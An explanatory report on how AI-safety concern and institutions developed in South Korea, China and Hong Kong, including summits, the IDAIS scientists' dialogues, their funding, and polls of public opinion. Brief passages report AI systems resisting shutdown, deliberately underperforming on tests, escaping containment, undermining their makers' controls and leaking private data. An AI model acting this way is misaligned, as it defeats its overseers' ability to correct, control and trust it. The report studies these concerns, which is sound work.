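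The largest identifiable longtermist spending on AI in Korea may have been on FAR.AI's one-day Alignment Workshop, which brought nearly 200 people to Seoul on 6 July 2026. Open Philanthropy had funded FAR.AI heavily. If the workshop took a third of the yearly sum in FAR.AI's 2024 grant for events, it cost about $300,000. Its page, *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026*, gives its purpose as understanding the potential risks of artificial general intelligence and finding ways to reduce them.

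FAR.AI probably chose Seoul because the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's largest meetings, was there that week. Earlier workshops in New Orleans, Vienna, Singapore and San Diego had also coincided with big conferences. FAR.AI's account published after the event, *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), lists Kimin Lee of KAIST, the state science and technology university, on the programme committee. But of the 26 speakers and moderators it names, three worked for Chinese institutions and only one, the head of the government's safety institute, worked for a Korean one.

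### From Bletchley to the AI Basic Act

South Korea's government first signed a warning about catastrophic harm from AI in November 2023, at the British summit at Bletchley Park. The declaration said the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" (quoted in *AI Safety*, a set of introductory slides by Chon, 2024), and it mentioned problems in controlling such models.

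The leaders' declaration at the Seoul summit of May 2024 treated safety, innovation and inclusion as connected goals, which made the event less alarming than its predecessor. The ministers' statement was more specific about danger, and listed systems that evade human oversight, or that copy and adapt themselves without permission, among the possible sources of severe risk. Sixteen companies, including Samsung and the internet company Naver, also promised to decide in advance which risks from their models would be intolerable. Korean ministers had therefore issued a text that included loss of control while the local effective altruist movement was still small, with a Discord server and an unfinished translation.

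The government opened the Korea AI Safety Institute in November 2024, inside a state research institute for electronics and telecommunications. The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, and it took effect in January 2026. According to the OECD, the Act merged 19 bills. It provides for a national AI plan, a national committee and the safety institute, and it supports the industry with research money, data infrastructure and business clusters. Given the number of bills, legislators were plainly interested in AI for their own reasons, including promoting the industry.

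At the Seoul workshop, the institute's director, Myuhng-Joo Kim, said that safety under the law means protecting citizens from AI risks and preserving trust in a society that uses AI. This is the responsible-AI framing, though it is broad enough to cover an extreme danger if officials came to believe in one. Korea's procurement agency is taking a similar approach, writing standards for the performance, reliability, transparency and risk management of the AI that the state buys.

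Kim is a computer scientist known for his work on AI ethics. Korea AI Safety Institute's *AISI Leadership* credits him with the "Seoul PACT", which it calls Korea's first declaration on AI ethics. PACT stands for publicness, accountability, controllability and transparency. He is president of an international association for AI and ethics, serves as vice-chair of the Korea Copyright Commission and contributed to the Basic Act. The inclusion of controllability shows that Korean ethicists wanted people to stay in charge of machines, but someone can want that for a hospital's scheduling software without expecting a machine to escape. The government chose an expert from an existing domestic field to run its safety institute.

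In October 2025 Kim told Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety bodies shifting focus to security risks*, that safety institutes around the world were turning from theoretical threats posed by the underlying models to security risks such as malicious use. The network he was describing had ten members, and the American government had by then changed its own policy. His remark suggests that Korea's priorities followed those of its partners, as they had earlier. Korea had almost no local movement convinced of extinction risk that might have objected.

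Loss of control remained a minor part of the agenda. From July 2025 the institute discussed its planned AI Risk Map, which sorts risks by cause, stage and actor, with the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank. IST called the map timely because of "growing concerns over diminishing human control of autonomous systems", but the Korean institute may have had different reasons for making it.

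Kim also announced a Korean edition of the 2026 International AI Safety Report, at an event where one of its lead writers spoke. According to a summary by the Korea Development Institute, a state think tank, the speaker warned of cyber attacks, malfunctions and disrupted labour markets (KDI). The report itself discusses loss of control under malfunctions, but a Korean who read only the summary would probably take the word to mean ordinary breakdowns. The full translation will give officials a careful account of the argument about loss of control in their own language, and it did not depend on the grant for the handbook.

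At the workshop Kim was more interested in AI agents than in superintelligence. A six-month joint study with Singapore's institute had tested agents in twelve scenarios, and both teams found that an agent can complete its task perfectly and still leak private data. Kim thought the computing used to train a model was a poor guide to when the state should require a safety evaluation, because a small specialised model can do serious harm. He proposed also considering what the model has shown it can do, how autonomously it acts, which tools it can reach, how widely people use it and how sensitive the field is. Autonomy would matter to anyone worried about loss of control, but Kim's argument applies equally to an agent that mishandles medical records.

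### Who brought in the language of extreme risk

Foreign governments were the most important source of South Korea's official interest in AI safety. The wording on catastrophe and human oversight entered Korean official texts through two summits, and the institute followed similar bodies in Britain, the United States, Japan and Singapore. Longtermist money may have had an indirect influence, because Open Philanthropy had funded British research centres such as GovAI, which could have shaped what Britain put on the agenda. But that influence would have affected every government at the summits, including those that later dropped the subject, so it cannot explain why some countries took extinction more seriously than others.

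Kilnam Chon, an internet pioneer and professor at KAIST, is the clearest case of a Korean scientist using the language of existential risk. His slides date from November 2024, six months after the Seoul summit, so he did not introduce the idea to the government. The slides define AI safety as a field "particularly concerned with existential risks posed by advanced AI models" and list an encyclopedia entry among their references. The first organisation covered is the Future of Life Institute, and the reading list includes Dan Hendrycks's textbook, Stuart Russell's lectures and a video about AI and the end of humanity. There is no sign that Chon had a grant. He drew on texts, some from donor-backed organisations, much as Takahashi did in Tokyo. The thirteen slides do not show how strongly he holds the view or who heard him present it.

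Companies played a smaller part. Samsung and Naver accepted the summit's language on intolerable risks, but they signed the same commitments as American and European companies, so they probably did not write the wording.

The organisations that longtermist donors support arrived later. Their main appearance in Seoul was in July 2026, half a year after the Basic Act came into force, at FAR.AI's workshop and the government institute's second international conference, held over the following two days. The Ministry of Science and ICT's invitation, *Seoul Forum on AI Safety & Security*, lists the Future of Life Institute, best known for calling for a pause in AI development, as a partner alongside Microsoft, Google, the testing consortium MLCommons and the Seoul company AIM Intelligence, but does not mention money. The programme covered standards, governance, AI agents and practical attacks on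 AI systems.

Foreign support for discussing AI in Korea doesn't come only from people who worry about extinction. In November 2025 the Goethe-Institut, Germany's cultural institute, held a two-day workshop in Seoul on ethics, power and responsibility (Choi, *Shaping AI*).

South Korea is best described as a country where safety institutions grew without the extinction framing. It acquired a safety institute and an AI law when almost no longtermist money had arrived, which counts against the idea that such grants are needed to produce either. It is weaker evidence on whether grants create fear of extinction, because the grants and the fear were both scarce, as people who think the fear depends on the money would expect.

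Japan also had very little money, but its volunteers kept a study group going and several of its academics took up the subject independently. Korea had equally capable engineers, and its government had already discussed loss of control in public, but the country's few effective altruist organisers worked mainly on malaria and a translation, and one of them moved to Massachusetts. A grant might have kept him in Seoul, though it is hard to see what else it could have paid for in such a small group.

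## China and Hong Kong: scientists' dialogues, state documents and foreign money

The 2023 survey by Cuevas and colleagues lists no effective altruism group in any mainland Chinese city. Its one entry for China is the China Global Priorities Group, which worked remotely on China's part in solving the world's most serious problems. Yet several of the country's most senior computer scientists have signed statements calling AI a possible threat to human existence, and Chinese officials have asked since 2021 that AI stay under human control. Longtermist donors abroad support the organisation that runs the meetings where the scientists signed the statements. Whether those donors could have caused the concern depends largely on whether their funding came first.

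### Five meetings of scientists

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring Chinese and Western scientists together for a few days to agree on a public statement. Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang convened the first one in October 2023. Yao, a dean at Tsinghua University in Beijing, is China's only Turing Award winner. Zhang, also a Tsinghua professor, is a former president of the internet company Baidu. FAR.AI organised the event, according to its own *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023). Its partners were the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), Russell's research group at Berkeley, and the Ditchley Foundation, which hosts private discussions at a country house near Oxford.

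| Place | Dates | Partners | Subject of the statement | Signatories working in mainland China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford | 18–20 October 2023 | CHAI, Ditchley Foundation | The need for coordinated global action | 4 of 19 |
| Beijing | 10–11 March 2024 | Beijing Academy of AI | Red lines that no AI system should cross | 13 of 24 |
| Venice | 5–8 September 2024 | Berggruen Institute | AI safety as a global public good | 12 of 32 |
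| Shanghai | 22–25 July 2025 | Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, Shanghai AI Laboratory | AI systems that deceive people | 15 of 32 |
| London | 17–19 April 2026 | Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Cyber and biological attacks that use AI | Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang among them |

The dates of the Ditchley meeting come from *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) by the ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency. The organisers released the statement on 31 October, the day before the British government's summit at Bletchley Park. The signatory counts come from the lists in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. The lists include 25 different people from mainland institutions, of whom only Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang signed all of the first four statements.

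The Ditchley signatories wrote that AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades", according to CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). They called on governments to register the most capable models, and on developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Besides the two founders, the Chinese signatories were Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and HongJiang Zhang, then chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI (BAAI), a government-backed research institute.

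IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from the scientists' meeting in Beijing, lists five things that no AI system should do: copy or improve itself without human approval, seek undue power, help to design weapons of mass destruction, carry out damaging cyberattacks by itself, or mislead its makers or regulators about any of these. The nine new Chinese signatories included Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs; Xue Lan, a Tsinghua scholar who advises the government; Zhang Peng, chief executive of the AI developer Zhipu; and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher and one of effective altruism's founders, also signed.

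The Venice signatories again warned of catastrophe for all of humanity from malicious use or a loss of human control, in a passage that Futurism quoted. Their IDAIS statement, *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, would also require developers to show their own governments that a system will not cross the red lines.

By the time of the Shanghai meeting, the scientists thought that some existing AI systems had shown the ability and tendency to undermine their makers' controls. The signatories included two people from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research body that tests AI models.

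The London statement is mostly about people using AI to attack hospitals, power grids or water supplies, or to make pathogens. Loss of control appears only near the end, among the later dangers that the current wave of cyberattacks should warn governments about. Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) has the full text in Chinese and English. The focus changed because the signatories expected small groups to gain some of the cyber capabilities of states within a year. This would be a strange direction for the series if donors had wanted the dialogues mainly to spread the idea of extinction.

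### The Safe AI Forum's money

The Safe AI Forum, which runs the dialogues, began in 2023 as a project of FAR.AI, its fiscal sponsor. According to *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025), it was an independent non-profit by May 2025, and FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, had joined its board in a personal capacity. Fynn Heide, the forum's co-founder, was a research scholar at GovAI, which Open Philanthropy has funded, when he signed the Ditchley statement. The organisers therefore came from the longtermist donors' network, although the Chinese scientists did not.

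Open Philanthropy gives no dates for its two grants to the forum, worth $1,167,513, but they cannot predate the forum. The Packard Foundation, which is not a longtermist funder, gave $300,000 for the dialogues in 2025 and $150,000 for core support in 2026, each for twelve months. IDAIS says the forum takes no money from corporate AI laboratories. The size of any support from the Astralis Foundation is unknown.

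Known grants to the forum total about $1.62 million. If the forum had spent all of it on the five dialogues, each would have cost about $323,000, close to the $300,000 estimated for one of FAR.AI's workshops. But the forum also employs policy researchers, and the Chinese hosts may have paid for rooms and meals in Beijing and Shanghai. None of the grants is clearly for the Ditchley meeting, which took place when the forum was less than a year old.

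These grants are large for AI safety funding connected with Asia, but they paid for organisers' time and meetings between busy people. A Turing Award winner has no financial need to please the Safe AI Forum. The organisers are therefore the people most likely to have adopted a donor's language to get a grant, but they were working on extreme AI risk before they founded the forum.

### Concordia AI and the legal obstacles

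Concordia AI, the Beijing organisation that helped to run a workshop at the Singapore hub, works much like a think tank for Chinese AI safety. It tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, publishes a yearly report on AI safety in China and writes a regular English-language newsletter, *AI Safety in China*. In July 2026 it held a forum at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, where Bengio and Xue Lan spoke.

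Concordia AI's finances are unclear. *Brian TSE* (2025), the Singapore Conference on AI's profile of Concordia's founder, calls it a social enterprise, which usually means an organisation that sells services for a social purpose. Its earlier name, Concordia Consulting, also suggests that it earned fees. Neither that profile nor GovAI's *Brian Tse* names a donor. A public list of Concordia's clients and grants would show whether foreign money supports it.

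Tse's career shows how texts and people reached China without any known grant. He left investment banking at J.P. Morgan to work on AI safety, became an affiliate of GovAI, wrote the Chinese version of OpenAI's charter and advised writers of AI books on publishing in China. Some effective altruists abroad hoped for far more of this. In the online discussion *Does China have AI alignment resources/institutions?*, jskatt thought it would be "extremely valuable" to introduce Chinese students and professionals to the safety of artificial general intelligence. A Concordia analyst replied with material about Chinese institutions already sympathetic to the subject, taken from a talk in February 2022, twenty months before the Ditchley meeting.

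Chinese law makes it much easier for a foreign foundation to pay for an international meeting than for a salary in Beijing. Under a law in force since January 2017, an overseas non-profit must either register an office with the police, which requires an official body willing to supervise it, or file each temporary activity through a Chinese partner. People and groups in mainland China may not accept money from an overseas non-profit that has done neither. The law also forbids overseas groups to fund political activity, without defining the term. Exchanges between universities come under separate rules. A Tsinghua professor can therefore attend a dialogue with little trouble, while a student society in Wuhan could break the law by accepting $5,000 from California for a reading group.

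American politics is another obstacle. The United States has placed BAAI, which co-hosted the Beijing dialogue, on its Entity List, which restricts exports to the organisations on it. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, also mention proposed American legislation against joint AI research with China. A foundation might reasonably decide that the political damage a grant in Beijing would do it in Washington outweighs what the grant could achieve. Funders and recipients would both have reason to keep any such grant out of public lists, so the lack of published grants in mainland China is weak evidence that none exist.

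### What Chinese scientists and officials had already said

Singer and colleagues, who interviewed dozens of people, date worry about catastrophic AI risk among Chinese technical experts to the late 2010s. This concern entered policy in 2021, when the Ministry of Science and Technology published ethical norms that call for AI always to remain under human control. Xue Lan chaired the advisory body that wrote them. In 2019, Fu Ying had led work on a set of AI principles that included keeping AI safe and controllable.

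In these early texts, "controllable" can mean several things. Chinese has one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security, and the government at the time regulated AI mainly to stop it producing content that the Communist Party disliked. An official could therefore endorse human control of AI while thinking only of censorship or of a faulty machine.

Statements made at a United Nations Security Council briefing on AI on 18 July 2023, three months before the Ditchley meeting, are much less ambiguous. China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, said that the technology must not become a "runaway wild horse" and that people must be able to press a stop button at critical moments. Zeng Yi said there would be a risk of AI causing human extinction in both the short and the long term. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes both speeches. MIRI wants governments to cooperate on the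 dangers of advanced AI, so it had reason to choose the most encouraging passages, but it gives the speeches' dates and sources.

| Person | Earlier public record | First IDAIS statement signed |
|---|---|---|
| Fu Ying | 2019: principles asking for controllable AI | March 2024 |
| Xue Lan | 2021: norms asking for human control of AI | March 2024 |
| Zeng Yi | March 2023: pause letter; July 2023: extinction warning at the United Nations | October 2023 |
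| Andrew Yao | None found, but he convened the first dialogue | October 2023 |
| Ya-Qin Zhang | None found, but he convened the first dialogue | October 2023 |

Zeng is the clearest case of concern that came first. He signed the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement in May 2023, so he had some contact with donor-backed organisations, but this doesn't show that he received a grant, and he has a post at a state academy. The record for Fu and Xue shows an earlier interest in controlling AI but not in extinction, and either the dialogues or the news could have led them from one to the other. Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang must have cared about the subject before they agreed to convene a meeting on it, but it is unclear for how long or who persuaded them.

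Singer and colleagues describe a rise in Chinese technical research on alignment during the same period, including long surveys of methods for keeping more capable systems in line with human intentions. Chinese researchers also built SALAD-Bench, a test that covers whether a language model would help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Researchers could do this work without fearing extinction, but it gave scientists who were concerned about it results to discuss and colleagues with relevant skills.

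### Whether the meetings changed anyone's mind

The Beijing dialogue had the best chance of spreading the concern, since it brought in company heads and gave the scientists a second day with senior Chinese officials. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, FAR.AI's announcement, presents the event as a collaboration with BAAI. Digital Watch's *Western and Chinese researchers identify ‘red lines’ to prevent AI existential risks* describes the officials' attendance as a sign of tacit state support. IDAIS reports that the officials were enthusiastic about the statement, but organisers are likely to remember their own meeting favourably, and officials are often polite to distinguished guests.

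The participants' later actions are better evidence. Of the nine Chinese newcomers who signed in Beijing, five signed again in Venice or Shanghai. Three of the four who did not came from business. Zhipu is the most suggestive case. Two months after Zhang Peng signed in Beijing, his company became the only Chinese one to accept the safety commitments at the Seoul summit. The dialogue may have persuaded him, but BAAI may have invited him because he was already interested, or Zhipu may have wanted foreign customers to see it beside Google and Microsoft.

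Four months after the Beijing dialogue, the Communist Party's leaders adopted the goal of creating a system to supervise AI safety. They mentioned it alongside pandemics and cybersecurity, but the official explanation of the decision referred to jobs, privacy and international relations. At about the same time, Yao told an audience that foreign donors had not assembled, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, that AI would eliminate people if they did nothing, either through the machines themselves or through malicious users.

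*Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, published by FAR.AI, includes Ya-Qin Zhang's 2024 claim that governments, including China's, had used the dialogues' statements as a source when drafting policies and regulations. As a founder of the dialogues, Zhang had reason to think well of their influence, and he did not name a regulation. Still, the claim is plausible because he and several other signatories often talk to Chinese officials.

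The clearest institutional result is the China AI Safety and Development Association, whose leaders include Xue, Yao and Zeng. They launched it in Paris in February 2025 as China's counterpart to other countries' safety institutes. In the launch document, they ask for early warning thresholds for systems that may pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans". When India and France announced their institutes a month earlier, neither mentioned that advanced AI might be hard to control. India has had far more visible effective altruist groups and courses than China, so a country's official language on extreme risk does not seem to follow the number of local groups or grants.

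Singer and colleagues conclude that the Chinese government backed the association mostly because it wanted a place in international discussions, although they believe the experts' concern is genuine. When they wrote, the association had no staff or budget of its own and did not test models. Its English name puts "safety" before "development", while its Chinese name reverses the order. The scientists also kept their own opinions. In an article about the launch, Fu Ying defended releasing models openly, as many Chinese companies do, and disagreed with Bengio, who thinks that open release of very capable models could be catastrophic.

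They give much of the credit for making AI safety respectable in China to the Bletchley summit and the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement, which showed officials that foreign governments and famous scientists took it seriously. China joined the summit because the British government had invited it, and signed the declaration. The Safe AI Forum's grants paid for meetings that did something similar on a smaller scale. They gave Chinese scientists who were already concerned prestigious allies, a shared text and a reason to see officials. That could have helped the scientists persuade others at home, but the dates of their own first statements can't be used to measure this effect.

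Chinese leaders have since gone further. In April 2025 the Politburo, the party's top leadership body, held a study session on AI, and the official summary referred to "unprecedented risks and challenges". Later that year a Chinese representative told the Security Council that people must keep AI under control at all times, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*. State media used the phrase "loss of control" after another leadership study session, according to *AI Safety in China #25*, from February 2026. Xi Jinping used it himself at the World AI Conference in July 2026, when he asked for measures to "forestall loss of control".

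In September 2026 China's main standards body for cybersecurity and AI published version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which raised the possibility of AI improving itself faster than people can foresee or control. MIRI reports that the framework also covers cases from industry in which models resisted being shut down, deliberately underperformed in tests or escaped containment. By then, events in AI laboratories had given Chinese officials their own reasons to worry, as the common-cause account would predict. The two most senior Chinese founders of the dialogues had been making much the same argument for three years, and the officials may have recalled it when the evidence arrived.

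### Hong Kong: open doors and little money

Hong Kong has its own legal system, and residents can start an effective altruism group or take a foreign grant without the permits required on the mainland. Effective altruists have organised there since 2015, when a group began at the University of Hong Kong. Cuevas and colleagues report that by November 2023 EA Hong Kong had five core organisers, two of whom the EA Infrastructure Fund paid. More than 200 people belonged to its online workspace, 107 had taken its introductory course since 2020, and its fortnightly socials drew 8 to 20 people. The group had just registered as a company so that it could become a charity and encourage effective giving, which suggests that its main interest was not AI.

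Local academics engaged more closely with the extinction argument. Two philosophers at the University of Hong Kong, Nate Sharadin and Frank Hong, were fellows of the Center for AI Safety, and a colleague, Brian Wong, worked on existential risk from AI and relations between China and the United States. In September 2023 the university started a master's degree in AI, ethics and society that covered AI safety, with about 90 students. Lingnan University had a centre for global catastrophic risk. The fellowships linked Sharadin and Hong directly to an organisation that exists to warn of extinction, but philosophers usually apply for such fellowships because the subject already interests them. The University of Hong Kong, not a foreign donor, offered the master's degree, which probably introduced more people to the argument than EA Hong Kong did that year.

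Fu Jie, an academic on the 2023 list, was then a visiting scholar at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, working on safe language models. He appears to have since moved to the mainland, where a researcher of the same name signed the Shanghai statement in 2025 as a member of the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

AI Safety Hong Kong, the city's first organisation devoted to the field, began holding events in April 2026. Kenneth Chan, who runs EA Hong Kong, brought the team together. He is almost certainly the "Kenneth" whom the EA Infrastructure Fund was paying in 2023, so a small foreign grant for community organising may have helped to produce the group. The group itself has received no funding, and its members pay the costs themselves and work on it around full-time jobs. Many had already taken courses from BlueDot Impact or similar programmes, and Tzu Kit Chan, an adviser in the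 United States, spent more than 20 hours coaching them.

The group's monthly reading sessions draw 20 to 25 people, about three times the average at AI Safety Tokyo's weekly sessions. More than 40 people usually register for the 25 to 30 places. Its monthly online talks draw over 50 live listeners, but they join from around the world, so the figure is weak evidence of interest in Hong Kong. The organisers worry that the label "AI" attracts many people who will never work on safety.

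They asked donors on Manifund for $20,000 to continue for another year, $60,000 to grow, or $85,000 to add a conference for about 150 people in mid-2027. None of the money would pay the core team. The largest sum is about a quarter of what the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended for the Singapore hub in 2025. In an automated review attached to the request, Anthropic's Claude praised the attendance but warned that some funders may avoid work connected with China.

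The organisers want to influence the mainland's AI industry. They argue that Hong Kong is where Chinese AI companies raise money and set up international businesses, and report that a growing number of people cross the border from Shenzhen to attend. But mainland law treats Hong Kong non-profits as overseas bodies, so the group would face the same registration rules as an American foundation if it tried to run a programme in Shenzhen. In the request, the organisers promise to deal with government in Hong Kong only through official consultations, and state that none of their work breaks national security laws.

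Language may limit the group's members as much as law does, and they fear remaining a small circle of English speakers. The $60,000 plan includes translating their material into Chinese, so a donor who gave only the $20,000 minimum would fund another year of work mostly in English.

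## What surveys and signed statements show about concern by country

Several leading Chinese scientists have warned that people could lose control of AI, and Chinese officials now use similar language, yet the Chinese public is among the least worried in the world. In September 2026 Gallup, working with Microsoft, published a survey of about 1,000 adults in each of 37 countries. It asked people who had heard of AI whether it would mostly help or harm people in their country, and whether it would make their own daily life better or worse. In China 93 per cent answered both questions positively, according to Crónica's *Estudio global revela optimismo hacia la IA* (2026). In Singapore 77 per cent expected AI to help the country and 83 per cent expected it to improve their own lives.

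By contrast, Cave's *Many countries are optimistic about AI, poll finds* and Crónica both put the United States among the most worried countries. Cave reports that only 36 per cent of Americans saw AI as mostly helpful, whereas Crónica gives 36 per cent as the share who expected harm.

Five days earlier, Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, had published its own survey of 37 countries under a gloomier headline, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026). It describes pessimism about jobs and economic inequality. The two surveys are compatible, since someone may expect AI both to improve daily life and to put other people out of work. But they show how much a country's apparent level of concern depends on the question.

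### Excited, nervous or both

Pew's previous survey, from early 2025, asked people in 25 countries whether they were more concerned than excited about AI, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Interviewers phoned people in Japan and South Korea and visited them in India, according to Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025). Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025) reports that half of Americans were more concerned than excited, compared with 19 per cent of Indians and 16 per cent of South Koreans. The low South Korean figure does not mean that most people there were unconcerned, since 61 per cent of South Koreans, like 55 per cent of Japanese, felt both equally, according to New Space Economy's *What Does the World Think About Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

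The polling company Ipsos asks about excitement and nervousness over AI products in separate questions, so a person can say yes to both. The table combines its 2026 results with Pew's figures from 2025. Dashes mark missing figures.

| Country | More concerned than excited (2025) | Excited by AI products (2026) | Nervous about AI products (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | – | 83% | – |
| India | 19% | 79% | 63% |
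| South Korea | 16% | 74% | – |
| Singapore | – | 61% | 58% |
| Japan | – | 47% | 31% |
| Britain | – | 29% | 62% |
| United States | 50% | – | – |

Most of the Asian figures for 2026 come from Ipsos (2026), the Japanese ones from PR Times' *45% of Japanese Respondents Say AI Has Significantly Changed Their Daily Lives* (2026), and the British ones from Ipsos' *The British reserve*. Indians were about as likely as Britons to be nervous about AI but nearly three times as likely to be excited. The Japanese were half as likely as Indians to be nervous and much less likely to be excited, so which of the two countries is more "concerned" depends on whether concern means nervousness or a lack of excitement. Sasakawa Peace Foundation's *AI Pessimism in Japan* reports that Japanese respondents have little confidence that AI will improve their lives or society, and they seem to doubt its benefits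 more than they fear it.

The samples also differ by country. Ipsos' *World Affairs* (2023), an earlier survey, describes its Japanese, South Korean, British and American samples as representative of adults under 75, but its Singaporean sample as more urban, educated or affluent than the population. If Ipsos still samples this way, the Singaporean figures mostly describe well-connected people, who hear more about AI than others do.

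Trust in AI follows a similar pattern. The University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025) surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries, including all five Asian countries in the table, between November 2024 and January 2025. TelecomLive's *India leads in AI Trust, but concerns remain* reports that 76 per cent of Indians expressed confidence in AI. Human Resources Online's *New global study reveals high public adoption of AI across 47 countries* reports that close to 65 per cent of people in Singapore saw AI as trustworthy, the highest share among the Asian countries on that measure. The two figures come from different measures, so they cannot be used to rank India and Singapore. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* finds that people in emerging economies, above all China and India, trust AI more than people in rich ones, even after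 allowing for age and education.

East Asians were relatively unworried about AI before ChatGPT was released. For the 2019 World Risk Poll, Gallup asked 154,195 people in 142 countries about "machines or robots that can think and make decisions" on behalf of the Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British safety charity. Only 11 per cent of East Asians, and 9 per cent of people in China, thought these would mostly harm their country over the next 20 years, compared with 47 per cent of North Americans, according to The Next Web's *Study reveals big regional divides in views on AI risks*. The 2021 results for East Asia were much the same, with 57 per cent expecting AI mostly to help and 13 per cent expecting it mostly to harm, according to the Lloyd's Register Foundation's *People and countries with lower incomes most wary of potential harms*.

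### The same question about extinction

None of these questions mentions extinction or loss of control. People who are nervous about AI products may be thinking of fraud, deepfakes or their jobs, and people who are excited about them may still want governments to guard against disaster. Pollsters have asked about general feelings far more often than about extinction or catastrophe. Ready Research's *AI Public Opinion Polling*, a database of 1,785 questions, has 161 on people's emotional response to AI, from 37 countries, and 13 on concern about extinction or catastrophe, from ten.

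A British government survey from October 2023, shortly before the Bletchley summit, asked people in several Asian countries the same question about extinction. For the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *International survey of public opinion on AI safety*, the polling company Deltapoll questioned between 1,090 and 1,164 adults online in each of nine countries, including Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. It asked whether they agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

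Agreement was highest in South Korea, at 56 per cent, and lowest in Germany, at 40 per cent. Japan, Singapore, Britain and the United States fell between them. With samples of this size, each figure has a margin of error of about three points, so the gap between South Korea and Germany is too large to be due to chance.

The same respondents also said whether AI brings more risks or more benefits. The largest group chose benefits in South Korea, where support for treating extinction as a priority was highest, and risks in Germany, where it was lowest. Using the general question to measure concern about extinction would therefore have put these two countries in the wrong order.

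Agreeing with the sentence is still weak evidence of fear, because it takes no sacrifice and a person can think extinction very unlikely and want governments to prevent it anyway. The result also depends on how the pollster asks. In June 2023 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation within effective altruism, put the same sentence to American adults. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* (Moss and Sleegers, 2023) reports that 59 per cent agreed and 26 per cent disagreed. In October Deltapoll found at most 13 per cent disagreeing in any country, including the United States. American opinion is unlikely to have changed that much in four months, so the answer options or the samples probably differed. The 13-point difference between the two American polls is nearly as large as the 16-point gap between South Korea and Germany.

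Disagreement is also hard to interpret. When Moss and Sleegers examined people's reasons, 36 per cent of those who disagreed said other priorities mattered more, and many of them named climate change. AI Impacts, a research group best known for surveying AI researchers, reviewed American polls and found that estimates of the chance of extinction by 2100 vary greatly with how the question is framed. It also found that Americans are less likely to worry about losing control of AI than about misinformation, automation and loss of privacy.

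There is less evidence about concern over loss of control in Asia. Deltapoll found that in nearly every country more than half of respondents were worried about people losing control of AI, but they were just as likely to worry about cyberattacks and biological weapons. In 2026 the British firm Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, including Japan, Singapore, India, Indonesia and Vietnam. According to GZERO Media (2026), loss of control was among the most common fears, and many people described AI "taking control". That summary combines all 15 countries, and Americans and Canadians were the most pessimistic about AI's effect on society, so they may account for much of the fear about loss of control.

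The most direct recent question was not asked in Asia. For a Politico poll in September 2026, Public First asked adults in the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Spain and Germany how great the risk was that AI would destroy humanity. Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* reports that more than half in each country saw at least a moderate risk. Among Americans, 17 per cent thought it almost certain, 20 per cent saw a substantial risk and 26 per cent a moderate one, according to 72news.ru's *Опрос Politico показал опасения американцев перед искусственным интеллектом*. This question measures belief in the danger much better than the sentence about priorities does, and asking it in Seoul or Delhi would be more informative than another poll about excitement.

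### Researchers and signatories

Surveys of AI researchers ask for probabilities, which avoids some of these problems. According to *Polls and surveys*, a summary by PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to AI development, researchers in AI Impacts' 2022 survey gave an average probability of 14 per cent to a really bad outcome, such as human extinction. The median was 5 per cent, so a minority with very high estimates raised the average. In 2023 the average was between 14 and 19.4 per cent, depending on the wording. These figures pool researchers from every country, so they cannot show whether a typical researcher in India or China is more worried than one in the United States.

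Survey results depend heavily on who is asked. Safety researchers who answered a survey on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical work on AI safety, gave a median probability of 20 per cent to an existential catastrophe caused by too little technical research, and 30 per cent to one caused by AI systems not doing what their operators intended. AI Impacts asked different questions, but much of the gap between its results and these must come from who answered, since people who think the danger is negligible have little reason to join the forum.

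Signed statements are even harder than surveys to break down by country. The Center for AI Safety published the names and affiliations of the signatories to its 2023 statement on extinction, but no totals by country. Sorting the names by affiliation would count Geoffrey Hinton, who was born in Britain, as Canadian, and a Chinese-born professor at Berkeley as American.

A bigger difficulty with signed statements is that organisers ask people they know, who pass the request to colleagues. Suppose one in ten professors in both the United States and South Korea would sign if asked, and the organisers reach 500 Americans and 20 Koreans. The list would have 50 American names and two Korean ones, even though professors in the two countries were equally concerned. Koreans who refused and Koreans who were never asked are both missing from the list, so readers can't tell them apart.

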